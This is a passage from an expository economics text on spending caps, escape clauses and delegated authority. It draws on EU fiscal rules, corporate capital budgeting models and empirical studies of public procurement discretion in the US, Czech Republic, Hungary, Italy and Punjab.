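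A control account records how far each government departs from its spending path. If the deviation exceeds 0.3 percent of GDP in one year or 0.6 percent cumulatively, the European Commission must write a report, which can lead to an excessive deficit procedure. According to the European Parliament's summary of the rules, this requirement applies only when the country's debt is above the reference value of 60 percent of GDP and its budget is not close to balance. The EU thus relaxes the limit on spending when the outcome is good, much as Halac and Yared's combined rule would.

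The cumulative threshold stops a government from using the whole annual margin every year. A government that overspends by 0.25 percent of GDP each year never crosses the annual threshold, but it crosses the cumulative one in the third year.

In November 2026 the Commission assessed the draft 2027 budgets of 17 euro area countries and found eight compliant, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). Germany and Finland were among those at risk of non-compliance. Bonini (2026) points out in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* that the Commission faulted these two and the Netherlands, which had long been among the strictest defenders of the rules.

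Spain is well outside the band. The Commission expects Spain's cumulative deviation to reach 0.9 percent of GDP in 2026 and 1.3 percent in 2027, even after an allowance for defense (Barrionuevo 2026, *Bruselas pide a España corregir el desvío del gasto público*). It will review the final data in spring 2027 before deciding whether to propose an excessive deficit procedure.

Compliance with the spending limit does not guarantee a small deficit. *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission considers both Belgium and France compliant but expects each to have a deficit of 5.7 percent of GDP in 2028 if policies don't change. The article also notes that the EU has never fined a country or suspended its funds for breaking the fiscal rules. The threat of a formal penalty is therefore hard to believe. In 2003,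 France and Germany exceeded the earlier limits without even invoking an escape clause.

### Escape clauses in use

The EU's national escape clause lets a government exceed its spending path in exceptional circumstances if its debt remains sustainable. In March 2025 the Commission invited every member to use the clause for defense, and EU finance ministers approved the first 15 requests that July (Tidey 2025). In 2026 Spain became the 18th country allowed to use the clause. Italy applied that September, and in October the Commission backed its request and sent it to the Council for a decision.

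A government with the clause can exceed its path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year through 2028, as long as the excess comes from higher defense spending. The Council of the EU says the ceiling is needed to protect public finances, and that it will settle the exact amounts once it has data on what each government spent. Belgium needs the clause to comply. Its net expenditure is due to grow by 3.1 percent in 2027, against a limit of 2.5 percent. Since government spending is about half of GDP, the excess is roughly 0.3 percent of GDP, which is within Belgium's defense allowance of 0.7 percent.

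The EU has already widened the clause to cover energy security. Guidelines from August 2026 let governments use it for this purpose up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total over 2026 to 2028 (Xinhua, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026). The overall ceiling is still 1.5 percent.

The EU's escape clause for defense spending differs from the one in the delegation model, where the principal spends resources to check whether the agent's need is real. The Commission had already agreed that Europe needed more defense spending, and it encouraged governments to apply. It checks where the money went and whether the debt is sustainable. Two-thirds of the EU's members use the clause, so it works more like a higher cap for defense spending. Eunews reported that Austria was allowed to use it even while under an excessive deficit procedure.

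That may be a sensible response to a need that everyone can see. But governments could relabel other spending as defense, or be unable to return to their old limits in 2029 because soldiers' pay and equipment upkeep continue. The EU has extended an exception before. It suspended its earlier fiscal limits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and kept them suspended until the end of 2023 after the war in Ukraine raised energy prices.

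The wording of an escape clause can matter a great deal, as it did in Germany. Until 2010, Germany could exceed its borrowing limit to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could cover almost any recession. As Halac and Yared describe, the newer clause applies only to natural disasters and unusual emergencies that the government cannot control and that seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve both its use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

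Germany used the new clause every year from 2020 to 2023. In November 2023 its constitutional court ruled that the government could not move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The court in effect carried out the check that an escape clause requires, but did so almost two years after parliament approved the transfer.

In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution instead of relying on the clause again. Defense and some security spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer count toward the borrowing limit, and a separate fund can borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate projects. The state governments, which previously had to balance their budgets, may together run a deficit of up to 0.35 percent of GDP. Unlike the EU's clause, the defense exemption has no ceiling and no end date, so Germany can comply with its own rule while exceeding its EU spending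 path.

### Simple or flexible rules

Supporters of simple rules can point out that a plain cap is often the best limit, even when society could choose a far more complicated one. In 1985 the economist Matthew Canzoneri conjectured that the best rule for a central bank with private information would be complex. Athey and her colleagues considered rules that could depend on all of the bank's past reports, and found that, under their conditions, the best rule ignores them. Voters and lenders can also see more easily when a government has broken a simple limit. With the EU's net expenditure indicator, they first have to know which measures count as one-off to tell whether a government has complied.

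Athey and her colleagues also raise the possibility that central banks in rich countries know little about the economy that outsiders don't. If so, the model gives no reason to let these banks depart from a prescribed policy, except in rare emergencies.

Supporters of flexible rules reply that a fixed limit is too strict in a recession and too loose in a boom. Governments break strict limits more often, and each breach makes the next one easier. The International Monetary Fund recommends adjusting fiscal limits to forecasts of the economic cycle. Halac and Yared's work on limited enforcement supports this, because when society expects a great need for spending, a strict limit would trigger frequent, costly penalties.

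The theory supports simple caps less strongly than it first appears. Athey and her colleagues note that the best inflation cap would generally change with publicly observable conditions. Their cap is a single number only because they left such conditions out to keep the model simple. The argument for a cap concerns information that only the government or the central bank has. If unemployment figures are public and hard to manipulate, a deficit limit can rise automatically with unemployment without giving the government more discretion.

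## Spending limits for managers

Most large firms limit how much their managers can invest without approval. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2024), Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes surveyed the chief financial officers of 115 diversified companies in Western Europe in spring 2010. Ninety-seven percent of the companies required central approval for investments above a set size. The thresholds ranged from €1,000 to €65 million, with a median of €500,000. On average, 39 percent of capital spending needed no approval from headquarters.

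### An allowance that the manager can ask to raise

In *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, Harris and Raviv (1996) explained such budgets as a response to managers who know more than headquarters and want as much capital as possible. Headquarters gives the division an initial allowance. The manager can ask for more, but headquarters may then audit the request before releasing the money. This is a version of the cap with an escape clause.

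If a manager always wants more money, headquarters has to give the same amount to every project it doesn't audit, unless it pays bonuses. As a result, the best projects can get too little money and the worst ones too much.

For example, suppose that spending k on a project whose right size is s returns 2√(sk). At the right size, the project returns twice its cost, and any further dollar returns less than a dollar. Spending k instead of s costs headquarters (√s − √k)². The right size is equally likely to be $1 million, $4 million or $9 million, and an audit costs $0.6 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

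| Right size | Spending without audits | Loss | Spending if headquarters audits the largest projects | Loss, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.67 | | 0.37 |

Like other escape clauses, audits let headquarters lower the spending limit. But the smallest project is still overfunded, and the middle one is now underfunded.

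If an audit cost more than $1.5 million, headquarters would do better to give every project $4 million and audit none. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, reached the same conclusion about a manager who divides money among projects and over time. Headquarters delegates more when investigating projects is expensive, because delegation avoids that cost. It can do this because the manager's preferences are similar to its own, though not identical.

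### An account that carries over

A manager with only one project has no use for unspent money. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) shows that headquarters can then gain by paying the manager a bonus for leaving money unspent. Suppose the manager values a dollar of investment as much as 25 cents of pay. In the example with three sizes, headquarters should raise the allowance to $2.56 million and pay 25 cents for every dollar left unspent. The manager is then willing to spend only $1.78 million on the smallest project. The average loss, including the bonus, falls from $367,000 to $356,000.

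A manager who expects more projects already has a reason to save, as long as headquarters lets the division keep what it doesn't spend. Malenko's main model uses this incentive. Projects arrive at random, and only the manager knows when one has arrived and how good it is. The best arrangement works as follows:

1. Headquarters opens a spending account for the manager and adds to it over time, up to a maximum balance.
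2. The manager can spend the balance on any project without approval.
3. Headquarters sets a threshold for project size. The manager can pass a project to headquarters by claiming that it deserves more than the threshold.
4. Headquarters audits every project it receives. If the claim is true, it pays for the whole project and leaves the account unchanged. If the claim is false, it refuses to pay and empties the account.

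The account restrains the manager because a dollar spent today is not available tomorrow. In the model, the manager gets the same private benefit from a dollar spent on any project, and so loses nothing by dividing the money between present and future projects as headquarters would like. Like any fixed total, the account works less well if the manager has favorite projects.

An impatient manager would still rather spend now than later. Headquarters offsets this by letting the unspent balance grow. In Malenko's numerical example, the manager discounts the future at 12 percent, so the balance would have to grow at 12 percent if headquarters never paid for a project directly. It can grow more slowly when headquarters also pays for large projects, since the manager benefits from those without using the account. Once the balance reaches its maximum, headquarters stops adding to it and pays the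 manager bonuses instead.

### Why headquarters pays for large projects

The same return formula can show where to put the threshold. Suppose the account holds $16 million, exactly enough for the small projects the division expects, and then another project turns up. If the manager pays for it from the account, it is best to cut every project by the same proportion. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, again with an audit cost of $0.6 million.

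| Right size of the new project | Spending on it from the account | Left for the other projects | Total loss | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 15.06 | 0.02 | Manager, from the account |
| 4 | 3.20 | 12.80 | 0.22 | Manager, from the account |
| 9 | 5.76 | 10.24 | 1.00 | Headquarters, after an audit |
| 20 | 8.89 | 7.11 | 4.00 | Headquarters, after an audit |

The threshold is about $6.8 million, where the loss from using the account equals the cost of an audit. The manager decides on projects below this threshold and pays for them from the account, while headquarters audits larger projects and pays for them separately.

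Headquarters should audit the $9 million project even though the account could cover it. Without an audit, the loss would be $1 million, with $0.36 million from spending too little on the new project and $0.64 million from spending too little on the others. Funding the new project in full from the account would increase the loss to $1.83 million, because the others would have to share $7 million instead of $16 million. If headquarters waited until the account was empty before auditing anything, much of this harm would already have happened.

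Headquarters has no reason to charge an audited project to the account. The audit already prevents the manager from exaggerating, and a charge would only take money from later projects.

In this example, the threshold rises with the cost of an audit, from $4.25 million if an audit costs $0.25 million to $9 million if it costs $1 million. This agrees with Harris and Raviv's result. Malenko found that costlier audits raised the threshold in every numerical case he tried, but he did not prove that they always do.

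Spending also jumps at the threshold. A project just below $6.8 million gets about $4.8 million from the account, while one just above it gets the full $6.8 million from headquarters. In the model, this gives the manager a reason to exaggerate the size of projects. In a firm where approval means delay and awkward questions, managers may instead split a purchase to stay under the threshold.

### Imperfect audits and visible results

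In the basic model, an audit always reveals the truth, so headquarters can pay for the whole of a large project. Malenko also considers a cheaper audit that sometimes finds nothing. The best schedule then has two thresholds. The manager decides on small projects, and headquarters uses the cheap audit for medium ones and the reliable but expensive audit for the largest.

If the cheap audit finds nothing, headquarters still pays in full for the smaller medium-sized projects. For the larger ones, the manager must pay part of the cost from the account.

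To see why, suppose the account holds B and the cheap audit reveals the truth with probability p. A manager who falsely claims a project of size k gets k and keeps B if the audit finds nothing, but loses everything if it succeeds. Honesty is worth at least as much if

(1 − p)(k + B) ≤ B,

or k ≤ pB/(1 − p). With $16 million in the account and an audit that works one time in three, the threat of losing the account deters false claims of up to $8 million. For a $9 million project, the manager must contribute at least $1 million after an inconclusive audit. A manager with less in the account has less to lose, so the cheap audit deters only smaller lies.

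Random audits lead to a similar arrangement. Headquarters audits each project above the threshold with some probability. It pays in full if the audit confirms the claim, and shares the cost with the manager if it doesn't audit.

Headquarters may also see how projects turn out. Malenko studies this case, assuming that audits are too expensive to use. The manager pays for every project from the account, and headquarters adds to the balance after a visible success and deducts from it otherwise. A manager who expects a project to fail then has less reason to spend heavily on it. But a good project can fail by bad luck or succeed in ways that headquarters can't measure, and the deduction then leaves too little money for later projects. The less often success is visible, the closer the best arrangement comes to the ordinary account.

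### How well the theory fits the surveys

Firms have used tiers of authority for a long time. Malenko cites a 1986 study by Ross in which the plant manager at a typical company decided on small projects and sent larger ones to higher levels. Malenko suggests that an investment committee might act as the cheaper audit and the chief executive as the more expensive one.

The survey by Hoang and colleagues fits several predictions about how much authority firms delegate. The table shows the average share of capital spending that did not need approval from headquarters.

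| Comparison | Share without central approval |
|---|---|
| Large firms / small firms | 46% / 29% |
| Firms with less / more conflict between headquarters and divisions | 44% / 32% |
| Firms with lower / higher debt | 45% / 31% |

The difference between large and small firms makes sense if headquarters has less time to study each project in a large firm. The second comparison fits the basic result that a more biased agent should get less discretion. Both are correlations, though. Chief financial officers who distrust their division managers may see the conflict as worse and grant less authority. Of the companies that Hoang and colleagues approached, 11.6 percent completed the survey, and more than half of those that did were in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

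The chief financial officers surveyed broadly agreed with the theory's assumptions about managers. Of these officers, 71 percent agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and 56 percent agreed that division managers prefer to run large divisions. About half said that forecasts of cash flow and project value tend to be too high. Few thought that managers would work harder if they ran independent companies, so overspending appears to be a bigger concern in these firms than laziness.

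Malenko's model matches the survey less closely above the threshold. In the model, managers submit only projects that deserve the money, so headquarters approves every one. The surveyed firms approved 78 percent of proposals on average and closely examined only 69 percent. The rejections suggest that some managers ask for money they shouldn't get, or that headquarters and managers honestly disagree about a project's merits. Headquarters may not examine every proposal closely because it deliberately uses spot checks, or because its approval is sometimes nominal, as Aghion and Tirole described.

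Firms also seem to set thresholds less carefully than would be optimal in theory. Many thresholds are round numbers such as €100,000 or €500,000. But their general level is sensible, since the median rises from €100,000 among the firms that invest least to €10 million among those that invest most.

In *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2011) found that chief executives delegate more in large or complex firms. They delegate less when they know a lot about a project, have an MBA, have been in the job for a long time or receive more of their pay as incentives. The finding about knowledge supports Aghion and Tirole's argument that headquarters should keep decisions it already understands. Hoang and colleagues report that, in the version published in 2015, top executives delegated investment and capital allocation more often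 than other financial decisions.

Thresholds are weak evidence for Malenko's model in particular, because Harris and Raviv's simpler allowance also produces them. A sharper test would measure a division's investment after a large project. The division should invest less afterwards if the money came from its own account, but its later investment should be unaffected if headquarters paid. Malenko also proposes using changes in the cost of audits, such as when a new airline route makes a plant easier to visit. One earlier study found that such routes increased plants' investment and productivity, but it did not cover who had authority over the spending.

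### Budgets that expire

Unlike with Malenko's account, managers with many real budgets lose whatever they haven't spent at the end of the year. In the earlier example, suppose a manager has $9 million left in December but only $4 million worth of good projects. If the money will expire, the manager spends all $9 million, and headquarters' profit on those projects falls from $4 million to $3 million. A manager who could keep the remaining $5 million would have a reason to save it.

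Décaire and Sosyura, in *On a Spending Spree*, found this pattern in advertising by 539 US firms between 2010 and 2019. They could not see the budgets, so they compared each manager's spending with the previous year's. In the last month of the budget year, spending rose by 44 percent when managers had spent less than the year before. It fell by 46 percent when they had already used up the previous year's amount, whatever opportunities were available.

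Advertisements bought late in the budget year brought in less revenue and cost more per viewer, and some lost money. When a firm moved the end of its budget year from June to December, the poor results moved too, so the season alone cannot explain them. Late advertisements did no worse than others when the budget year ended while television networks were selling their best slots for the coming year, because managers with money left over then had something good to buy.

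Letting managers carry over unspent money would help only if they trusted headquarters not to take it back. Décaire and Sosyura found that managers who finished the year with a surplus tended to get less the next year. Malenko assumes that headquarters can commit to the rules of the account, but if headquarters treats savings as proof that a division needs less money, managers have no reason to save.

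Firms also rarely adjust budgets as circumstances change. In a 2020 survey that Décaire and Sosyura cite, only 10 percent of executives said they revised their advertising budgets during the year in response to market conditions. Annual budgets are easy to administer, and they still limit overspending. The year-end waste was greater in firms with more layers of management, where headquarters presumably finds it harder to judge individual purchases. Chicago Booth's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog* reports that waste was also greater where monitoring was lax, for instance because the chief executive owned few shares.

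### Discount authority for salespeople

Firms face a similar problem when they decide how large a discount a salesperson may offer without approval. The salesperson learns what a customer might pay, but may care more about closing the sale than about the profit on it.

Suppose a product has a list price of $100 and costs $20 to make. The salesperson can tell that a customer's maximum price is equally likely to be anywhere between h − 100 and h dollars. At a price of P, the chance of a sale is then (h − P)/100. The firm's expected profit is

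(P − 20)(h − P)/100,

which is highest at a price of (h + 20)/2. A salesperson who earns a percentage of revenue prefers the price that makes P(h − P)/100 as large as possible, which is h/2. This is $10 lower for every customer. The salesperson therefore has a constant bias of 10 percentage points toward larger discounts, and the firm's loss grows with the square of the error, exactly as in the standard model.

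If h is uniform between 100 and 180, the best discount for the firm is uniform between 0 and 40 percent. The rule for the best cap gives a maximum discount of 30 percent.

| Rule | Firm's expected loss per customer |
|---|---|
| Same 20% discount for everyone | $1.33 |
| No limit | $1.00 |
| Discounts of up to 30% | $0.67 |

The bias is half the cost of making the product, so salespeople should have less discretion over products with thin margins. If the product cost $40 to make and the best discounts still ranged from 0 to 40 percent, the bias would be 20 points. The firm should then ignore what the salesperson knows and give every customer the same 20 percent discount.

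The firm could instead pay salespeople a share of the profit on each sale, not a share of revenue. In this example, that would remove the bias completely, so the firm could let them set any price. However, it would have to tell salespeople what each product costs, and some might still offer a discount to avoid the work of persuading a customer to pay more.

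## Telling from evidence whether a limit is too tight or too loose

The best cap depends on the agent's bias and on how often each state occurs, and headquarters may be unsure of both. But once a cap has been in force for a while, headquarters can use the record of what managers did under it to judge whether it is too tight or too loose.

### Many choices at the cap

Even under the best cap, many projects can be at exactly the cap, so a large share there does not by itself show that the cap is too tight. In the running example, the manager reaches the best cap of 0.9 in 20 percent of states. A more biased manager also reaches any given cap more often, as the table shows for a cap of 0.8.

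| Bias b | Share of projects at the cap | Average right size of those projects | The cap of 0.8 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.85 | too tight |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.80 | right |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.75 | too loose |

In this example, the manager with the most projects at the cap is the one whose cap should be lowered. If headquarters raised a manager's cap whenever it saw many projects there, it would give the most freedom to the most biased managers.

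The third column gives a better test, which headquarters can use without knowing the bias. The best cap equals the average right size of the projects at the cap, so headquarters can investigate a random sample of those projects and should raise the cap if their average right size is above it, or lower the cap if the average is below it. With a bias of 0.1, the average from a sample of 25 projects would usually be within 0.035 of the true average, which is close enough to show that a cap of 0.8 is too tight.

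The test fails if the investigators rely on the manager's own account of what the market warranted. It also fails if the recorded sizes are false, which is a common problem when agents can get around a limit.

### Reading a pile-up

Most limits in firms and governments work like escape clauses, allowing larger purchases with approval or under a stricter procedure. Even under the best escape clause, purchases cluster at the cap and none fall just above it, because agents who need slightly more settle for the cap. An empty range just above a limit therefore doesn't prove that agents are evading it.

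Suppose a firm starts requiring approval for purchases above $100,000. Over the next year, its divisions make 110 fewer purchases above the limit than headquarters expected from earlier years. They make 90 more than expected at the limit and 30 more than expected at about $20,000. The missing purchases would have cost $120,000 each. Headquarters matches orders by division, supplier and date, and compares each order with the final payment.

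| What the division did | Missing purchases | What the records contain | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought less | 40 | One order at $100,000 | $4.0 million |
| Understated the cost | 20 | One order at $100,000, with $20,000 added later | $2.4 million |
| Split the purchase | 30 | Orders for $100,000 and $20,000 from one supplier | $3.6 million |
| Gave up the purchase | 20 | Nothing | $0 |

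Of the 90 extra purchases at the limit, 40 are there because the limit works as intended and 50 because divisions evaded it. Spending fell by $3.2 million, but only $0.8 million came from smaller purchases. The rest came from purchases divisions gave up, which is a saving only if headquarters would have rejected them.

Headquarters can apply the sampling test to the 40 purchases that really shrank. It can't tell from the 50 evasions whether the limit is too tight, since a division may evade the limit to overspend or to avoid a slow approval for a purchase everyone would support. A better response to evasion than moving the limit may be to count all orders from one supplier within a few months as a single purchase, and to require approval for later additions to the price.

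Some of the 30 pairs of orders may be legitimate, because divisions sometimes need more of the same thing. Headquarters should therefore count only the increase in such pairs since the limit took effect. This count will still leave out purchases that a division split between two suppliers.

### Whether government buyers split their purchases

US federal agencies can make purchases below a set value based on informal quotations. Above that value, they usually need a formal evaluation plan, scored proposals and much more paperwork. In fiscal year 2011 the government raised this limit from $100,000 to $150,000. Carril (2019) found in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* that contracts had piled up just below the old limit and then moved to just below the new one.

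Carril tested in two ways whether agencies were splitting contracts. If they were, the pile-up should have disappeared among offices that bought only once from a given supplier in a year, but it looked almost the same there. A higher limit would also make splitting less necessary, so the number of contracts should fall. Carril used the trend in contracts far from either limit to estimate how many contracts agencies would have signed under the old limit. The higher limit instead led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra spending. Buyers had evidently been giving up some purchases to avoid the paperwork.

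Neither test would detect buyers who understate a price and add to it later. But Carril found that cost overruns fell on contracts that the higher limit exempted from the formal procedure, which is evidence against widespread understatement.

Understating a contract's expected cost was easier in the Czech Republic, where the buyer made the estimate and firms could bid above it. From July 2006, public bodies there could choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five and expected the contract to cost less than a limit, which for construction was 20 million crowns (about $1 million). Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that the number of construction contracts in the narrow band just below the limit rose by 156 percent after the reform. They estimated that about 11 percent of all contracts awarded under the new procedure were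 manipulated.

Construction contracts just below the limit also became three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. These firms charged 8.9 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, than other firms with contracts just below the limit. That looks like favoritism, though Palguta and Pertold could not measure the quality of the work, and some of the more expensive contracts may have been for larger jobs.

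A pile-up can also appear at a limit that has no effect, because people like round numbers. Czech contracts already clustered near whole millions before the reform, and American contracts cluster at multiples of $5,000. Headquarters should compare the pile-up at the limit with any pile-up at the same value before the limit existed, or at another round number where no rule changes.

### Comparing results on either side of a limit

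If buyers can't control which side of a limit a purchase falls on, purchases just below the limit should be similar to those just above it, except that buyers have more discretion over the ones below. Any difference in results is then an effect of discretion. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) studied Italian public works. Buyers had to hold an open auction for contracts above a certain value, but below it they could more easily restrict who was invited. When buyers had more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the observed results were no worse and may have been better. Repeated wins are ambiguous evidence, since a buyer may return to a firm because it does good work or because it belongs to a friend.

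Comparing contracts just below and just above a limit is misleading when buyers choose their side of it. In 2011 Hungary let buyers choose whom to invite for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints, about $90,000. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that prices relative to the estimate were 9 percent higher just below the limit than just above it, and that the winning firms were 32 percent less productive. But buyers who would have picked unproductive firms anyway were more likely to move their contracts below the limit. Szucs used the period before the reform to correct for this, and estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 8 percent and lowered productivity by 12 percent. Most of the productivity gap therefore came from the kind of contract that ended up below the limit.

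The size of the pile-up also helped Szucs estimate how much buyers valued discretion. When a politically connected firm took part, buyers were willing to give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to get below the limit. In simulations, the best limit was about 6 million forints, far below the actual one. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also concludes that discretion raises prices, leads to less productive contractors and benefits connected firms.

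### What happens when the limit moves

When a limit changes, researchers can compare purchases of the same size under both rules. In the United States, contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 needed the formal procedure before 2011 but usually did not need it afterwards. Carril found that after the change, cost overruns on these contracts fell by 32 percent and delays by 7 percent, compared with contracts of $50,000 to $75,000, where the rules had not changed.

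The two groups of contracts differ because the later one includes purchases that buyers would once have given up or shrunk. Carril argues that this difference is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the formal procedure is good at screening out wasteful purchases, these added purchases should have been worse than the others.

Carril then estimated a model of buyers and suppliers. In the model, officials who share the government's aims handle 82 percent of purchases, the formal procedure adds an average of $12,800 to the cost of a contract, and the best limit is $345,000. The actual limit has since risen to $350,000, but Carril's estimate uses prices from before 2011, so the best limit in today's prices would be higher.

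The Czech government lowered its limit for construction contracts from 20 million crowns to 10 million in 2012, then raised it to 50 million in 2016, according to *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024). Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found that contracts clustered below the limits before and after these reforms, and that less discretion led to lower final prices.

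Results from the first months after a change can be misleading. In the first year of the higher American limit, contracts clustered at both $100,000 and $150,000, perhaps because buyers had already agreed on terms or had not heard of the change. Carril left that year out. A change in the limit gives direct evidence only about purchases between the old and new levels. Carril's figure of $345,000 comes from the model, because no contracts of $200,000 or $300,000 in the data became subject to looser rules.

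### Removing approval at random

An experiment avoids the problem of buyers choosing their side of a limit. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. These officials normally need approval from a separate monitoring office to pay a supplier. The monitors can delay payment by asking for more documents.

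The researchers randomly assigned the officials to four groups. One group got more autonomy. Its members got about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and monitors could demand only a fixed list of documents for their other purchases. A second group could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third got both, and the fourth got neither. To compare equivalent items, the researchers recorded the exact features of more than 20,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as paper and cleaning products.

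Autonomy lowered prices by about 9 percent without changing what the officials bought. Bonuses alone lowered them by about 3 percent, which could be due to chance.

The effects of autonomy and bonuses on prices depended on how quickly monitors approved purchases. Bandiera and colleagues measured this by the share of approvals that monitors left to the last month of the budget year. Autonomy had no effect on prices where this share was below 22 percent, but lowered them by up to 20 percent with the slowest monitors. Bonuses lowered prices by about 6 percent where monitors were quick, but had no effect where the share was above 48 percent. An official who can't get a supplier paid on time has little control over the price. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the average effect.

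In most delegation models, the person who checks the agent acts in the principal's interest. Bandiera and colleagues instead let both the official and the monitor be either aligned with the public or misaligned, meaning corrupt or lazy. They illustrate the model with these prices:

| | No monitor | Aligned monitor | Misaligned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned official | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned official | 123 | 113 | 138 |

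Suppose half of the officials are misaligned. The average price is 111.5 without monitors. With monitors, it is 106.5 if all the monitors are aligned and 136.5 if none are. Removing the monitors therefore lowers the average price if more than one in six of them is misaligned, so requiring their approval is worthwhile here only if they are much more reliable than the officials they check.

The government still audited the cash purchases after the end of the year, so the experiment does not show that officials need no checks. It also cannot separate the effect of the cash from that of the list of documents. It covered simple goods whose quality is easy to record, so it provides little evidence about construction or consulting.

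An experiment in India took discretion away instead. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which a regulator inspected some factories for pollution, but required it to choose the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more than the others. The sample was 960 factories in the state of Gujarat, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, which has the same title.

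When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. A firm that looked only at the extra inspections might have decided that inspections don't work, when the problem was the rule for choosing them.

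### Why discretion helped in some places and not in others

The Hungarian and Czech limits seem to have been too loose, while the American limit and the approval rules in Punjab seem to have been too tight. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Carril studied how well suppliers carried out their contracts, while Szucs studied prices and suppliers' productivity. A rule could improve contract performance while making prices or productivity worse, or the reverse.

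Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, found this in the US Department of Defense, which must advertise purchases it expects to cost more than $25,000. Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60 percent and lowered prices by 6 percent. It also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely, mainly for services and complex purchases. A buyer who invites only known suppliers can keep out those who would bid low and perform badly, but this matters little for simple products such as printer paper. Carril and colleagues estimate that the department would save $104 million a year by advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones.

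Buyers also differ in their motives, even within one country, so a single limit will be too tight for some and too loose for others. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found that Italian contracts clustered below the limits only when appointed rather than elected officials ran the public body. Paltseva and Spagnolo, in *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement*, report that Swedish contracts also clustered below the limits only at certain kinds of authority.

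The Italian evidence on favoritism is mixed. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, found that a large increase in discretionary procedures in the 2000s barely increased the number of auctions won by firms under investigation for corruption. But when Italy raised a limit for public works from €500,000 to €1 million in 2011, firms with local politicians among their directors or shareholders won a much larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive. Favoritism need not involve a crime, so an organization that looks only for fraud may wrongly conclude that its limits are safe.

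### Approvals and overrides

If headquarters approves nearly every request without changes, the limit may be too low, and requiring approval may only add delay. But the approval rate can also be high because the rule deters unjustified requests, as in Malenko's model, or because headquarters is too busy to examine what it approves, as in the example with ten managers.

Headquarters can distinguish these cases by telling a random half of its managers that they no longer need approval for requests of a certain size. If their spending and results stay the same, approval had no useful effect. If they start to buy things that headquarters would have refused, approval was deterring them. Managers may need time to learn what they can get away with, so a short trial could understate the value of approval. Bandiera and colleagues found no such change during the year of their experiment.

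Records are more informative when a firm can see what would have happened without the manager's discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer.

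Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they noticed something the test did not measure, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers'. This comparison could mislead on its own, because a manager with an unpleasant workplace might both struggle to attract green applicants and lose staff quickly. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that green applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom the managers had preferred. These managers had too much discretion on average, though some of their exceptions may still have been right.

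## Setting a limit when the agent's bias is unknown

Past choices can show whether a limit suits the managers already working under it, but they are of little use for a newly hired manager or a newly released AI system. Headquarters then has to set a limit knowing only how likely different biases are. It can't rely on the manager's own answer, because a manager who wants to overspend has a reason to deny it.

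### Letting the manager choose a limit

Headquarters could offer several limits and let the manager pick one before learning the state. Headquarters would learn nothing from a choice between two caps, since every manager prefers the higher one. Adding floors can lead managers with different biases to choose differently, but the more biased manager may pick the higher range. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) gives an example with two ranges, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.9. A manager with a bias of 0.1 picks the lower range and one with a bias of 0.4 picks the higher, although headquarters would rather restrain the second manager more.

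A menu can help when agents differ in how much they will learn. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, Kováč and Krähmer (2013) study an agent who knows from the start how well it will interpret the information it receives later. They show that the principal can reproduce the result of any scheme by offering a menu of sets of permitted actions. The agent picks a set first, then receives its information and picks an action from that set. For uniform states and squared losses, they work out when a menu is strictly better than a single set.

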